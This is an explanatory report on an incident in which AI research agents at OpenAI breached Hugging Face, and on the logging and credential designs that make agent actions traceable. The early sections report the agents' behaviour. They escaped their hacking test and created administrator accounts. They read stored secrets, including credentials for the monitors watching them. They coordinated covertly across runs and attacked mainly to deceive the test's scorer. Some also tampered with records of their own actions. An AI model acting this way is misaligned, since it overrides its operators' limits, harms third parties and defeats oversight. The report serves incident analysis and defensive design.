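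The companies made the link without a system designed for it. They relied on OpenAI tracing the stored files and on Hugging Face having kept a record of which credentials it had replaced. OpenAI would have identified Hugging Face from the credentials even without the public disclosure. But the link came a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treats that delay as a main finding and judges OpenAI's monitoring inadequate.

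OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement on July 20 and announced it publicly the next day. The Record noticed that the companies' first accounts differed materially on how the agents had got in. OpenAI emphasised stolen credentials, while Hugging Face emphasised a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report includes both, so each company seems to have first reported the part it could see. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

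### Correcting the record about third parties

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline in late July and then corrected it. Dubach lists the changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The most important change for attribution came on July 30 and concerned the outside sandbox from which the agents had launched their attack. Hugging Face clarified that neither ExploitGym's maintainers nor their infrastructure had played any part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the sandbox and labelled it "CyberGym", the name of a related security benchmark. The sandbox included a feature that the official CyberGym software does not have.

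The sandbox was a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal said that the agents had not compromised its platform or the isolation between its customers. The chain also included a benchmark's name, and a reader could easily have blamed the benchmark, Modal or Modal's customer for something OpenAI's agents did.

Hugging Face also corrected the length of the incident. The whole recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, which is the relevant period for anyone searching other companies' logs for the same agents. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about two and a half days, the relevant period for checking which data they might have reached. The company had also described some of the customer files they reached as answer keys, but later said only that the files appeared to be connected to benchmark challenges. Dubach argues that dated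 corrections like these are a strength, because they preserve what each company knew and when.

### Containment at OpenAI

OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, a category that covers passwords and keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which was watching the agents.

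| Date in July | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test across its research sandboxes |
| 20, first hours | Terminated six pods (groups of running programs) that the models had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created |
| 20, later steps | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all, at first denied all outbound network access from the research sandboxes, and cut them off from the package server |
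| By 23 | Reported all workloads using the research model's family shut down, and locked the corresponding weights |
| 25 | Stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce output) for the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 | Found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic |

The response began with one test, then widened to the network and finally to the model itself. The first steps took hours, but OpenAI did not find the last running checkpoint until July 29, six days after staff had reported the whole model family shut down. A large developer may keep many saved versions of a model for different experiments, and one that handles few requests is easy to overlook. To withdraw a model quickly, an operator needs a complete list of its copies and a way to check that each has stopped, because reports from the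 teams running them may be wrong.

Deleting only the accounts OpenAI could see would not have been enough either, because an agent with the right secret key material could have made more. On July 19, in a separate test run, agents found such material in the package server's storage, where earlier agents had left it, and used it to create new administrator credentials. Shutting down only the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion would not have stopped these agents, which ran on a different internal model.

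OpenAI rebuilt the affected cluster, its database and its storage, and wiped the individual machines it knew the agents had compromised. It moved the research model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them. It did not allow ExploitGym to restart along with other work, and even lower-risk cybersecurity tests needed separate approval. This approach was far more cautious than the restart of July 7.

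### The revised response rules

OpenAI's new procedure relies heavily on *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which software examines the reasoning a model writes as it works, along with its actions. OpenAI previously used this mainly to monitor models its staff were using to write code. It now also monitors training and evaluation runs for its most advanced models, and wants to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

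OpenAI's goal is for the monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and whoever answers may end the experiment. If the teams cannot prove within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

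Staff let the June 27 run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless they could show that nothing was wrong. The rule would probably cause some unnecessary pauses. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alarm in 1 of every 100,000 runs (an invented rate), a million runs would produce about ten false alarms. Each one would interrupt legitimate research unless staff cleared it within half an hour.

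The rule might not have changed the decision of June 27. The responders had confirmed that the scanning was real, but they might still have called it a false alarm because scanning is normal in a hacking test. To prevent this, OpenAI needs to define in advance which behaviour counts as serious. It says it is developing a list of triggers that will include attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs. Responders found such coordination on June 27.

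A 30-minute limit could have made a large difference on July 19. If someone had answered the alert at once and paused the right runs by 12:35, the agents would not have read the 956 secrets two hours later. But OpenAI describes the limit as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, and that day's alert came from a separate security tool, so the limit will need to cover both.

OpenAI plans to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan. The protocol will specify which teams must take part and who may pause work, isolate systems, arrange to notify outsiders and approve a restart. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of test. Several of these measures were still plans when OpenAI published them on August 26.

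OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it publishes no test to support this. It did test a different safeguard, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, on recorded runs from the incident. It reports that in preliminary experiments this safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Even a successful test of the monitoring on these records would need careful interpretation, because OpenAI used hindsight about this incident to improve the monitors with which it reviewed past runs. If the deployed system benefited from the same work, it would be expected to do well on this incident.

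A day's warning is also useful only if somebody acts on it. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and it did not prevent the intrusion.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI invited two outside organisations to study how its agents had behaved: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping such models under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators had planned only the first visit, from July 29 to July 31, but returned twice in August because their early datasets were incomplete or hard to interpret.

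The investigators did not learn until their third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was part of an agent's name. They had thought it referred to a stage of a shared project. OpenAI eventually gave them about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. The investigators are confident that these records cover the vast majority of the relevant activity, though not all of it.

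They estimate from these records that about 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also revised the explanation of the motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. Agents also tried to tamper with records of their own actions and had some small-scale success.

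Three people could not read this much material in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One automated search missed cases that they found in other ways. The October practices suggest a cross-check with an unrelated model, but GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. That doesn't make the main counts wrong, but a second analysis with another developer's model would make them more convincing.

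The investigators could not run the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, presumably because the company had locked the weights. The records show what the agents did in July, but containing the model meant that nobody could change its instructions or environment and see whether it would do the same again.

OpenAI also set the dates in scope, from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. Forlini points out how narrow this window was. It excluded the training runs in May, when the message boards began, and the events of July 19. The two sides agreed on seven questions, about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The investigators did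 not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or how well the company investigated and corrected the problem. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims.

The evidence on the decisions of June 27 and July 7 thus comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company had outside help, including from the security firm CrowdStrike, which it hired to validate key findings. But the independent report can't be cited as support for OpenAI's account of its response, because assessing that response was outside the report's scope.

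Most of the reasons to doubt the investigators' independence come from their own disclosures. They took no payment beyond the credits, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of their work. It allowed them to publish only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than a hundred. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and they corrected it and changed its emphasis and tone.

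METR needs good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. The investigators openly acknowledge that this affected some of their choices in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their findings. There is no reason to doubt their good faith, and OpenAI gave them far more material than the public has seen. But investigators who depend on a company's invitation have less freedom than those who can demand records. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and that other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. The attorneys general could examine why the run continued on June 27 and who approved the restart on July 7.

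## Logs that let an action be traced

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations using a few details that happened to survive in both companies' records. Tracing depends less on luck when an operator records the same details for every agent action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guidance calls for recording these details when each event happens, because a record that software assembles only at the end of a task is a reconstruction.

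### The record of one deletion

Suppose the invented company had kept a full record of each deletion. The record for one of the 400 customers might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 10:42:17 UTC, record 5,127 | When did this happen, and is there a gap in the log before it? |
| User | Employee 214 | Who asked for the work? |
| Session | 88, started from session 87 | In which run did it happen? |
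| Agent and parent agent | Clean-up agent, copy 2; parent: records agent, copy 1 | Which agent acted, and which agent started it? |
| Model version | Snapshot dated August 14 | Which weights produced the request? |
| Prompt and harness versions | System prompt 31, harness 4.2 | Which instructions and software was the model running with? |
| Inputs read | Customer file 70213, including a note; stored copy and hash | What could have influenced the decision? |
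| Tool call and arguments | Delete customer 70213 | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Credential | Shared service account, token 552 | Which access should responders revoke? |
| Permission decision | Allowed under policy 7, which lets this account delete customers | Why did the system let the request through? |
| Human approval | None for this deletion | Did a person agree to this action? |
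| Result | Database removed one customer and 12 orders | What do staff have to restore? |

Without the list of inputs, the record would look the same whether or not the note existed. Infosecurity Magazine suggests also recording where each input came from, when the agent retrieved it, and whether it entered the agent's memory. A *hash*, a short code calculated from the text, can show whether anyone has since edited the note, but only a stored copy preserves the wording the agent read. Neither shows who wrote the note, so staff would have to check the customer file's edit history.

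Logs need separate fields for permission and approval because a system can permit an action that no person has approved. Even a recorded "yes" may not be an approval of the action that followed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external e-mail. The agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation for an e-mail to a press address, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that recipient and attachment. The firm's policy requires that approval, so if the server's log is complete, the e-mail disproves the claim. Similarly, an employee who clicked "yes" to removing duplicates has not approved the deletion of customer 70213.

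Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, planted failures in artificial agent logs and then searched for the evidence. They searched a plain log for the safety check on a destructive command and got 79 matches, only one of them correct, whereas looking up the dedicated field returned only the correct match. They wrote both the failures and the queries, so investigators of a real incident might benefit less.

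Their recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The recorder's records for a million actions would fill about half a gigabyte. Storing full prompts and documents would take far more space.

Some agents need less than this, and Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of one that only summarises public documents. For agents that change records or move money, it suggests testing the logs by picking one consequential action from last week and trying to explain it using only the records that exist today. SC Media, a security trade publication, proposes a stricter test, in which staff should be able to take any credential in active use and trace the chain from the acting agent back to a person within two minutes.

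### Joining the steps of a task

No single program can fill in the whole record. The harness has the session and the tool call, the permission server has the decision, and the database has the result, so the programs need a shared identifier to link their entries. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes widely used formats for this. It calls each step a *span*, which has a start, an end and its own identifier. Every span in a task also contains the identifiers of the whole trace and of its parent, the span that started it.

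The deletion might produce these spans, all with the same trace identifier:

| Span | Parent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The first agent receives the employee's request |
| 2 | 1 | The first agent starts the second |
| 3 | 2 | The second agent reads customer file 70213 |
| 4 | 2 | The model asks to delete customer 70213 |
| 5 | 2 | The harness runs the deletion tool |
| 6 | 5 | The database deletes the record |

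To join steps across services, each program sends the trace identifier and its own span identifier with every request, and the receiving program copies both into its record. An investigator who starts from the deletion in span 6 can follow the parents back through spans 5 and 2 to the employee's request. But parent links show only which step started which, so they don't connect the note in span 3 to span 5. The investigator still has to work out whether the note influenced the deletion.

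OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets standard names for many of the fields above, including the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that answered. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds the tool's name and an identifier for each call. The fields for running an agent or a tool don't cover the credential, the permission decision or a person's approval, so companies have to add those themselves.

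These conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had not officially released them there by August 21. They now also cover the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, including how to pass trace identifiers across that connection. A company that adopts the conventions should record which version it uses, or a later search may miss records with older field names.

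A trace breaks if any program along the way fails to pass on the identifiers. Suppose the first agent starts the second through a job queue that drops them. The second agent's harness then begins a new trace, so investigators find one trace that ends at the queue and another that begins with deletions nobody seems to have requested. They could match the two by time if only one job ran that morning, but this would be much harder at the invented company, where several agents made thousands of deletions through the same account.

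Some gaps in the logs can't be repaired. In another of Zhao's invented cases, the log entry for an e-mail has no identifier linking it to other records, and the firm has lost the permission server's log for that hour. Zhao argues that the correct finding is "undecidable", because the surviving records contain no approval but one may have existed.

Identifiers are also of little use if other programs can't interpret them. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal for the Drupal web publishing software, describes labels that connect a parent agent's calls with those of its sub-agents. The labels follow an undocumented convention, so every monitoring program has to rebuild the grouping itself, and no existing program could yet read the newest label.

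Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Sampling works well for measuring average speed, but a random 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing the trace of any given action, so actions that change data need a complete record.

### Detecting changes to a log

An intruder, an employee or an agent may try to alter a log afterwards, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a value of fixed length, and gives a very different value if even one character changes. The value stored with each record depends on the record and on the value before it:

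hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the current record, hᵢ₋₁ is the value stored with the previous record, and ‖ means the software joins the two before calculating the hash. The first record uses an agreed starting value.

A toy version shows why changing one record changes every value after it. It starts from 0. For each record, it multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The records 12, 40 and 25 then give the values 12, 23 and 85. If someone changes the second record from 40 to 41, the values become 12, 24 and 92. The third value changes even though the third record is the same. This rule would be useless in practice because anyone could find other records that give the same values. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding such records is practically impossible.

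Someone who controls the entire log can still change a record and recalculate every later value, so the company has to keep copies of recent values where that person can't change them. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, suggests write-protected storage or a *transparency log*, a shared list that accepts additions but no changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if only the operator holds the copies.

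Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten, but not changes to the final record, because no later record depended on it. To detect those too, they calculated a combined hash for every batch of 100 records. They also published the batch values on a public blockchain, so that two companies in a dispute could check a record without first agreeing on whom to trust. They put the cost at about $2.30 per 100,000 records, although fees vary. They consider write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

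A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the records since the software wrote them, but not that the records were true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to an agent's harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

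A chain also cannot show that the software recorded every event. If an agent sends an e-mail outside the logged path, there is no record of it, and the chain still passes verification. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders outside the agent's control for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation. Each recorder numbers its entries so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence, but the numbering cannot reveal an action that bypasses every recorder.

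### Comparing logs from different writers

The best check on a log is another log that someone else wrote.

| Writer | What the log can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | What the model reported doing | The model may be mistaken or make things up |
| Harness | The session, the instructions, the tool calls and their results | It misses actions that bypass the harness, and the harness may drop records |
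| Receiving system | Which requests arrived and what changed | It often lacks the session and the person behind the request |

Investigators need to check an agent's account of its own actions against other records. The log kept by the harness, the software that runs the agent, is usually more reliable. But Dai and colleagues found that this log was the only record in all sixteen agent frameworks they examined, and that none of the frameworks kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

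The researchers also found records that were incomplete even though no one had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected them and saved neither the model's reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one other kind of rejection, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model were missing tool calls that the model had made. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second log.

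Careful reading is a poor substitute for that second log. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered records. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Yet the AI models could often identify what had gone wrong in a run, in up to 91% of cases. A reader can therefore give a convincing account of an incident without noticing that the record has been altered.

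The second log, which the harness couldn't change, recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared it with the harness's record to find missing and invented entries. Using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The second log needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers used. The tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so longer work in other fields may be harder to check.

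Recording processes as well as model traffic helped reveal false test results. In 11 runs, a modified harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the harness's log. The record of model traffic also showed a pass, but the process record showed the failure in all 11 runs.

The invented company could compare its harness log with its database log in the same way. If the harness recorded 400 deletions and the database recorded 412 for the same session, the agent probably deleted 12 records by another route, such as a script it had written. If the database recorded 388, then 12 requests failed or the database log is incomplete.

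This comparison requires the database log to include the session. Many databases let a program attach a label to a connection or a comment to a query, and the harness could put the trace identifier there. But a program could supply a false label, so a separate credential for each agent would be stronger evidence.

### Model explanations and reruns

A stored chain of thought proves that the model produced that text at that point in the session. Suppose the second agent wrote that, according to a note in the file, customer 70213 was obsolete. Investigators would know that the note had reached the model and where to look first. They still couldn't conclude that the note caused the deletion, because the model might have deleted the record anyway. If the reasoning didn't mention the note, they couldn't rule it out as the cause either, since a model may not write down everything that affects its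 output. An explanation requested after the incident is even weaker evidence, because it is new text that the model produces from whatever history remains.

SC Media therefore advises companies to record a "decision trace" of what the agent had available at each step, what it selected, and what result it got. It treats summaries of a model's reasoning as an unverified supplement. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their records because it differs between models, it raises privacy concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. That seems too strict for a provider investigating its own model. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and would have had much less evidence about motive without them.

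Running the session again may not reproduce the deletion. OpenTelemetry has a field for the *seed*, a number that controls a model's random choices, but describes reusing a seed only as making the same result "more likely". The provider may also have updated its serving software or pointed the model's name to a newer version. The company's data has changed too, since the customer records are missing and somebody may have edited the note.

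Investigators can avoid some of these problems by giving the model the stored tool results instead of running the tools again, which could repeat the damage. Even if the model then requests the deletion every time, investigators still need the original logs to establish what happened that morning, because the repeated runs are only evidence of what the model tends to do.

### Privacy and retention

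The fields investigators most need often contain personal data. A prompt may describe a customer's illness, and a tool's result may include a password. OpenTelemetry therefore advises recording instructions, inputs and outputs only if the user turns this on, and it treats tool-call arguments and results as optional too. A company that kept these defaults would know that its agent had run the deletion tool 400 times but not for which customers.

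For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then study errors and delays without reading customers' prompts, and investigators can be given access to the content when they need it. The company can also delete the content before the rest of the record.

A log's content can be deleted without breaking its hash chain. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that calculates the chain from hashes of the content, so it can erase the encrypted content after the retention period, log the erasure, and still verify that nobody changed the remaining record. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record with a different key, so an auditor who needs three records out of a thousand can open only those three. They caution that destroying keys may not count as erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data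 protection law, partly because the remaining details may still identify a person.

Some business customers buy *zero retention*, which means that the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs. This removes the risk of a leak from the provider's archives, but it also leaves the customer without an independent copy. Dai and colleagues compared their second log with the provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched. A customer with zero retention couldn't make that check and would have to keep enough evidence of its own.

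How long logs should be kept depends partly on how long harm can go unnoticed. A log kept for 30 days would have been deleted before anyone noticed the false police tip from one of Anthropic's models. But keeping logs longer leaves more for an intruder to steal.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records should help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Zhao gives the revised starting dates as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

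Zhao notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't require hash chains or similar protection. A company could therefore keep its logs for six months and still be unable to show who authorised an action.

These duties probably wouldn't apply to the invented company's clean-up agent, because removing duplicate customer records is not one of the listed high-risk uses, but they would apply to an agent that screened job applicants. The GDPR applies to the personal data in both agents' logs, so the company would have to justify any customer data it keeps in them, even where the AI Act doesn't require logs.

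## Credentials that name the agent and the person it acts for

A database can log who requested a deletion only if the request includes that information. The invented company's agent identified itself only with a shared service account, so adding fields to the database log would not have helped. The company has to change the credentials its agents use to log in.

### Borrowed, shared and separate identities

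Companies usually give an agent access to another system in one of three ways.

| Arrangement | What the receiving system can record | What staff can revoke |
|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows an employee's login | The employee | The login, which also locks the employee out |
| Several agents share a service account | The account | The account, which stops every agent that uses it |
| Each agent has its own identity and acts under delegated authority | The agent and the employee it acts for | One agent's access, or one employee's grant to it |

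Letting an agent use a person's login is easy because the receiving system needs no changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards group for login systems, warns in its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. If the employee denied deleting a customer, such a log could not show whether the agent did it. Some services let a user create an extra token for an agent, which staff can cancel without locking the user out, but the log may still show only the user's name.

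A borrowed login can also hide an agent's limitations from the receiving system. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that logs in to a medical portal as a physician. The portal gives it every patient record, including a video that the agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks a standard warning that the agent didn't use all the information. If the login had identified a text-only agent, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

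Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared, by design, a single credential for the company's internal package server. OpenAI reports that agents used that credential to build their message board in May 2026 without exploiting any vulnerability, so their requests came from a login that was authorized to make them.

Sharing the credential presumably made it harder to tell which agent had done what, though OpenAI does not say so. A credential shared by many jobs doesn't show which job used it, so investigators would have needed other records, such as network addresses or job schedules. They evidently had some, because responders traced the scanning on June 27 to an ExploitGym run. Separating the individual agents within a run was probably harder. OpenAI also probably could not have revoked the credential for one job without cutting off the others that relied on it.

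### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

*Authentication* confirms who or what is making a request, and *authorisation* determines what that person or program may do. The invented company's database did both correctly for the service account, but it had no record of *delegation*, the grant by which the employee let an agent act for them.

Many online services already handle a simple form of delegation with OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one service limited access to another. For example, a traveller can let a calendar service read flight bookings from an airline without sharing their airline password. The airline's *authorisation server* issues the calendar service a token to present with each request. OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds a token with information about the user who logged in.

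Token exchange (RFC 8693), an extension to OAuth 2.0, lets a program trade one token for another that suits its next request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it before AI agents were common. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. When a program impersonates an employee, no system that receives its token can tell it from the employee. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for the employee.

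At the invented company, an exchange would work like this:

1. The employee logs in, and the company's authorisation server issues a *subject token* that identifies the employee. It can include a `may_act` entry, which names an agent that is allowed to act for them.
2. The agent's harness sends the server the subject token and an *actor token* that identifies the agent. It also states which system the agent wants to use and which permissions it needs.
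3. The server checks both tokens, whether this agent may act for this employee, and whether company policy allows the permissions. It can refuse, or grant less than the harness requested.
4. The server issues a new token that identifies both the employee and the agent. It normally also tells the harness how long the token will last.
5. The harness presents the new token to the database, which checks it before carrying out the request.

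The standard makes two of these safeguards optional. If the harness leaves out the actor token, the exchange can produce only an impersonation token, and the record doesn't identify the agent. The server can also accept requests from programs that haven't authenticated themselves, which may let anyone who steals a token trade it for others. A company that wants to trace its agents should require both the actor token and authentication.

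### A token for the deleted records

Suppose first that the records agent, which received the employee's request, removed the duplicates itself. A simplified version of its token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "employee-214",
  "scope": "customers:read customers:edit customers:delete",
  "exp": "11:00 UTC",
  "act": {
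    "sub": "records-agent-copy-1"
  }
}
```

Each entry is called a *claim*. The issuer (`iss`) is the server that created the token, and the audience (`aud`) is the system meant to accept it. The subject (`sub`) is the employee, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The scope lists the permissions, and `exp` is the expiry time, which a real token gives as a number of seconds. The server signs the token, so the database can detect any later change to it.

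In the invented case, the records agent started a clean-up agent to do the deleting. It should not simply hand over the token above, because the clean-up agent could then use it directly and the database would record the wrong agent. Instead, the records agent should obtain a token whose audience is the clean-up service, which the database would reject. The clean-up agent's harness then exchanges that token, along with an actor token of its own, for this one:

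```json
{
  "iss": "company-authorisation-server",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "employee-214",
  "scope": "customers:read customers:delete",
  "exp": "10:45 UTC",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-agent-copy-2",
    "act": {
      "sub": "records-agent-copy-1"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent making the current request, and the inner actor is the agent that passed on the work. A third agent would become the outer actor, with the other two nested inside. If the database stored these claims with each deletion, an investigator could follow the chain from the clean-up agent back to employee 214. The investigator would still need other logs to find the session, the model version and the note.

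Jones and colleagues specify that the receiving system must base its decision on the main claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors in the nested history as information only. Suppose the security team discovered at 10:40 that someone had tampered with the records agent. A database that followed the standard could not refuse the clean-up agent's token just because the records agent appeared inside it. The team would have to block the clean-up agent as well, or cancel its token.

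### Proving which program is running

To use token exchange, the clean-up agent must already have an actor token. Many programs prove their identity with a fixed key in a settings file, but anyone who copies the key can pretend to be the program.

*Workload identity* lets a running program, called a workload, prove its identity without a fixed key. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a common format for identifying workloads. SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, uses information about the company's machines to confirm which program is running. It then gives the program a short-lived cryptographic identity document, which it replaces automatically. Two programs with such documents can authenticate each other without sharing a password.

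This works well inside one company, but an outside organisation can't inspect the machines on which the check depends. The OpenID Foundation also argues that confirming which program is running isn't enough for agents, and recommends adding the model, its version and its capabilities to the identity. After a faulty model update, a receiving system could then block the affected version without blocking every agent. Each running copy of an agent still needs its own identity.

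### Short lifetimes and narrower permissions

Cancelling one token doesn't necessarily cancel others obtained with it. Under the token exchange standard, the new token has no lasting link to the old one, and each company decides whether cancelling the old token also cancels the new one. If staff cancelled the employee's subject token at 10:42, the clean-up agent's token might keep working until 10:45. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way for systems that support it to tell each other about such cancellations almost immediately.

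Short lifetimes limit the damage when a cancellation doesn't get through. In one example, Jones and colleagues use a token that lasts 60 seconds. But an agent that deletes ten records a second could delete 3,000 before a five-minute token expired. The white paper therefore suggests also limiting how many operations a credential allows. A token good for 50 deletions would stop the agent after 50, however fast it worked. This limit protects the company only if a person or a separate program checks the results before the server issues another token. If the harness can renew the token automatically, the agent can keep deleting records with little interruption.

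Cancelling tokens also leaves the agent's account in place, so the agent may be able to obtain new ones. The white paper distinguishes revoking an agent's access from *deprovisioning* it, which means permanently removing its identity and permissions from every connected system. Responders might revoke access while they investigate, then deprovision the agent if they decide not to restart it.

Each agent in a chain should also receive only the permissions its part of the task needs. In the example, the records agent could read, edit and delete customer records, but the clean-up agent's token left out editing. Where possible, harnesses should request permissions for one system at a time, because a token applies every permission it contains to every system it covers. A request for permission to read and delete in both the customer and order databases produces four rights, including the right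 to delete orders, even if the agent only needed to read them.

With token exchange, the authorisation server issues every narrower token, so the company can enforce its rules in one place, but each exchange takes time. Other formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent add restrictions to its own token and pass it to another agent without contacting a server. They suit networks where agents start many helpers quickly. However, the issuer may not know which restricted copies exist, and the white paper describes revoking them as a largely unsolved problem. The invented company would probably do better with a central server, because being able to stop a deletion matters more to it than saving a few milliseconds.

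### What a valid token does not prove

Even a complete chain of tokens would not show that the employee wanted customer 70213 deleted. South and colleagues distinguish permission to use a resource from permission to perform a task. Computers can reliably enforce resource permissions, such as letting an agent read one folder but not another, but tasks are harder to define. For the task "remove duplicates", the nearest permission in the token is `customers:delete`, which covers every customer in the database.

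South and colleagues suggest that a model translate the user's instructions into formal rules, which the user then checks. They leave how reliably models can do this to later research. For the clean-up, the most useful rule would allow the database to delete only records on a list of duplicates that the employee had reviewed. The employee might not read several thousand entries carefully, but a rule that each deleted record must have a surviving match would catch most mistakes.

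A token can also record the purpose of the delegation. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, recommends a claim for the purpose and defines an optional claim for constraints such as time limits. An investigator who found "remove duplicate customers" in the token could see that deleting a live customer exceeded that purpose. The database couldn't enforce that instruction by itself, because it would need a way to identify duplicates.

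The company could also ask the employee to approve particular actions. The white paper describes Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the authorisation server contacts the user on a trusted device while the agent continues with other work. The request can include a message about the proposed action, which helps if the user gave the original instruction hours earlier. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties approval more closely to the action. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), it records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate linked to the contents of the transaction, so approval for one purchase doesn't cover a different one.

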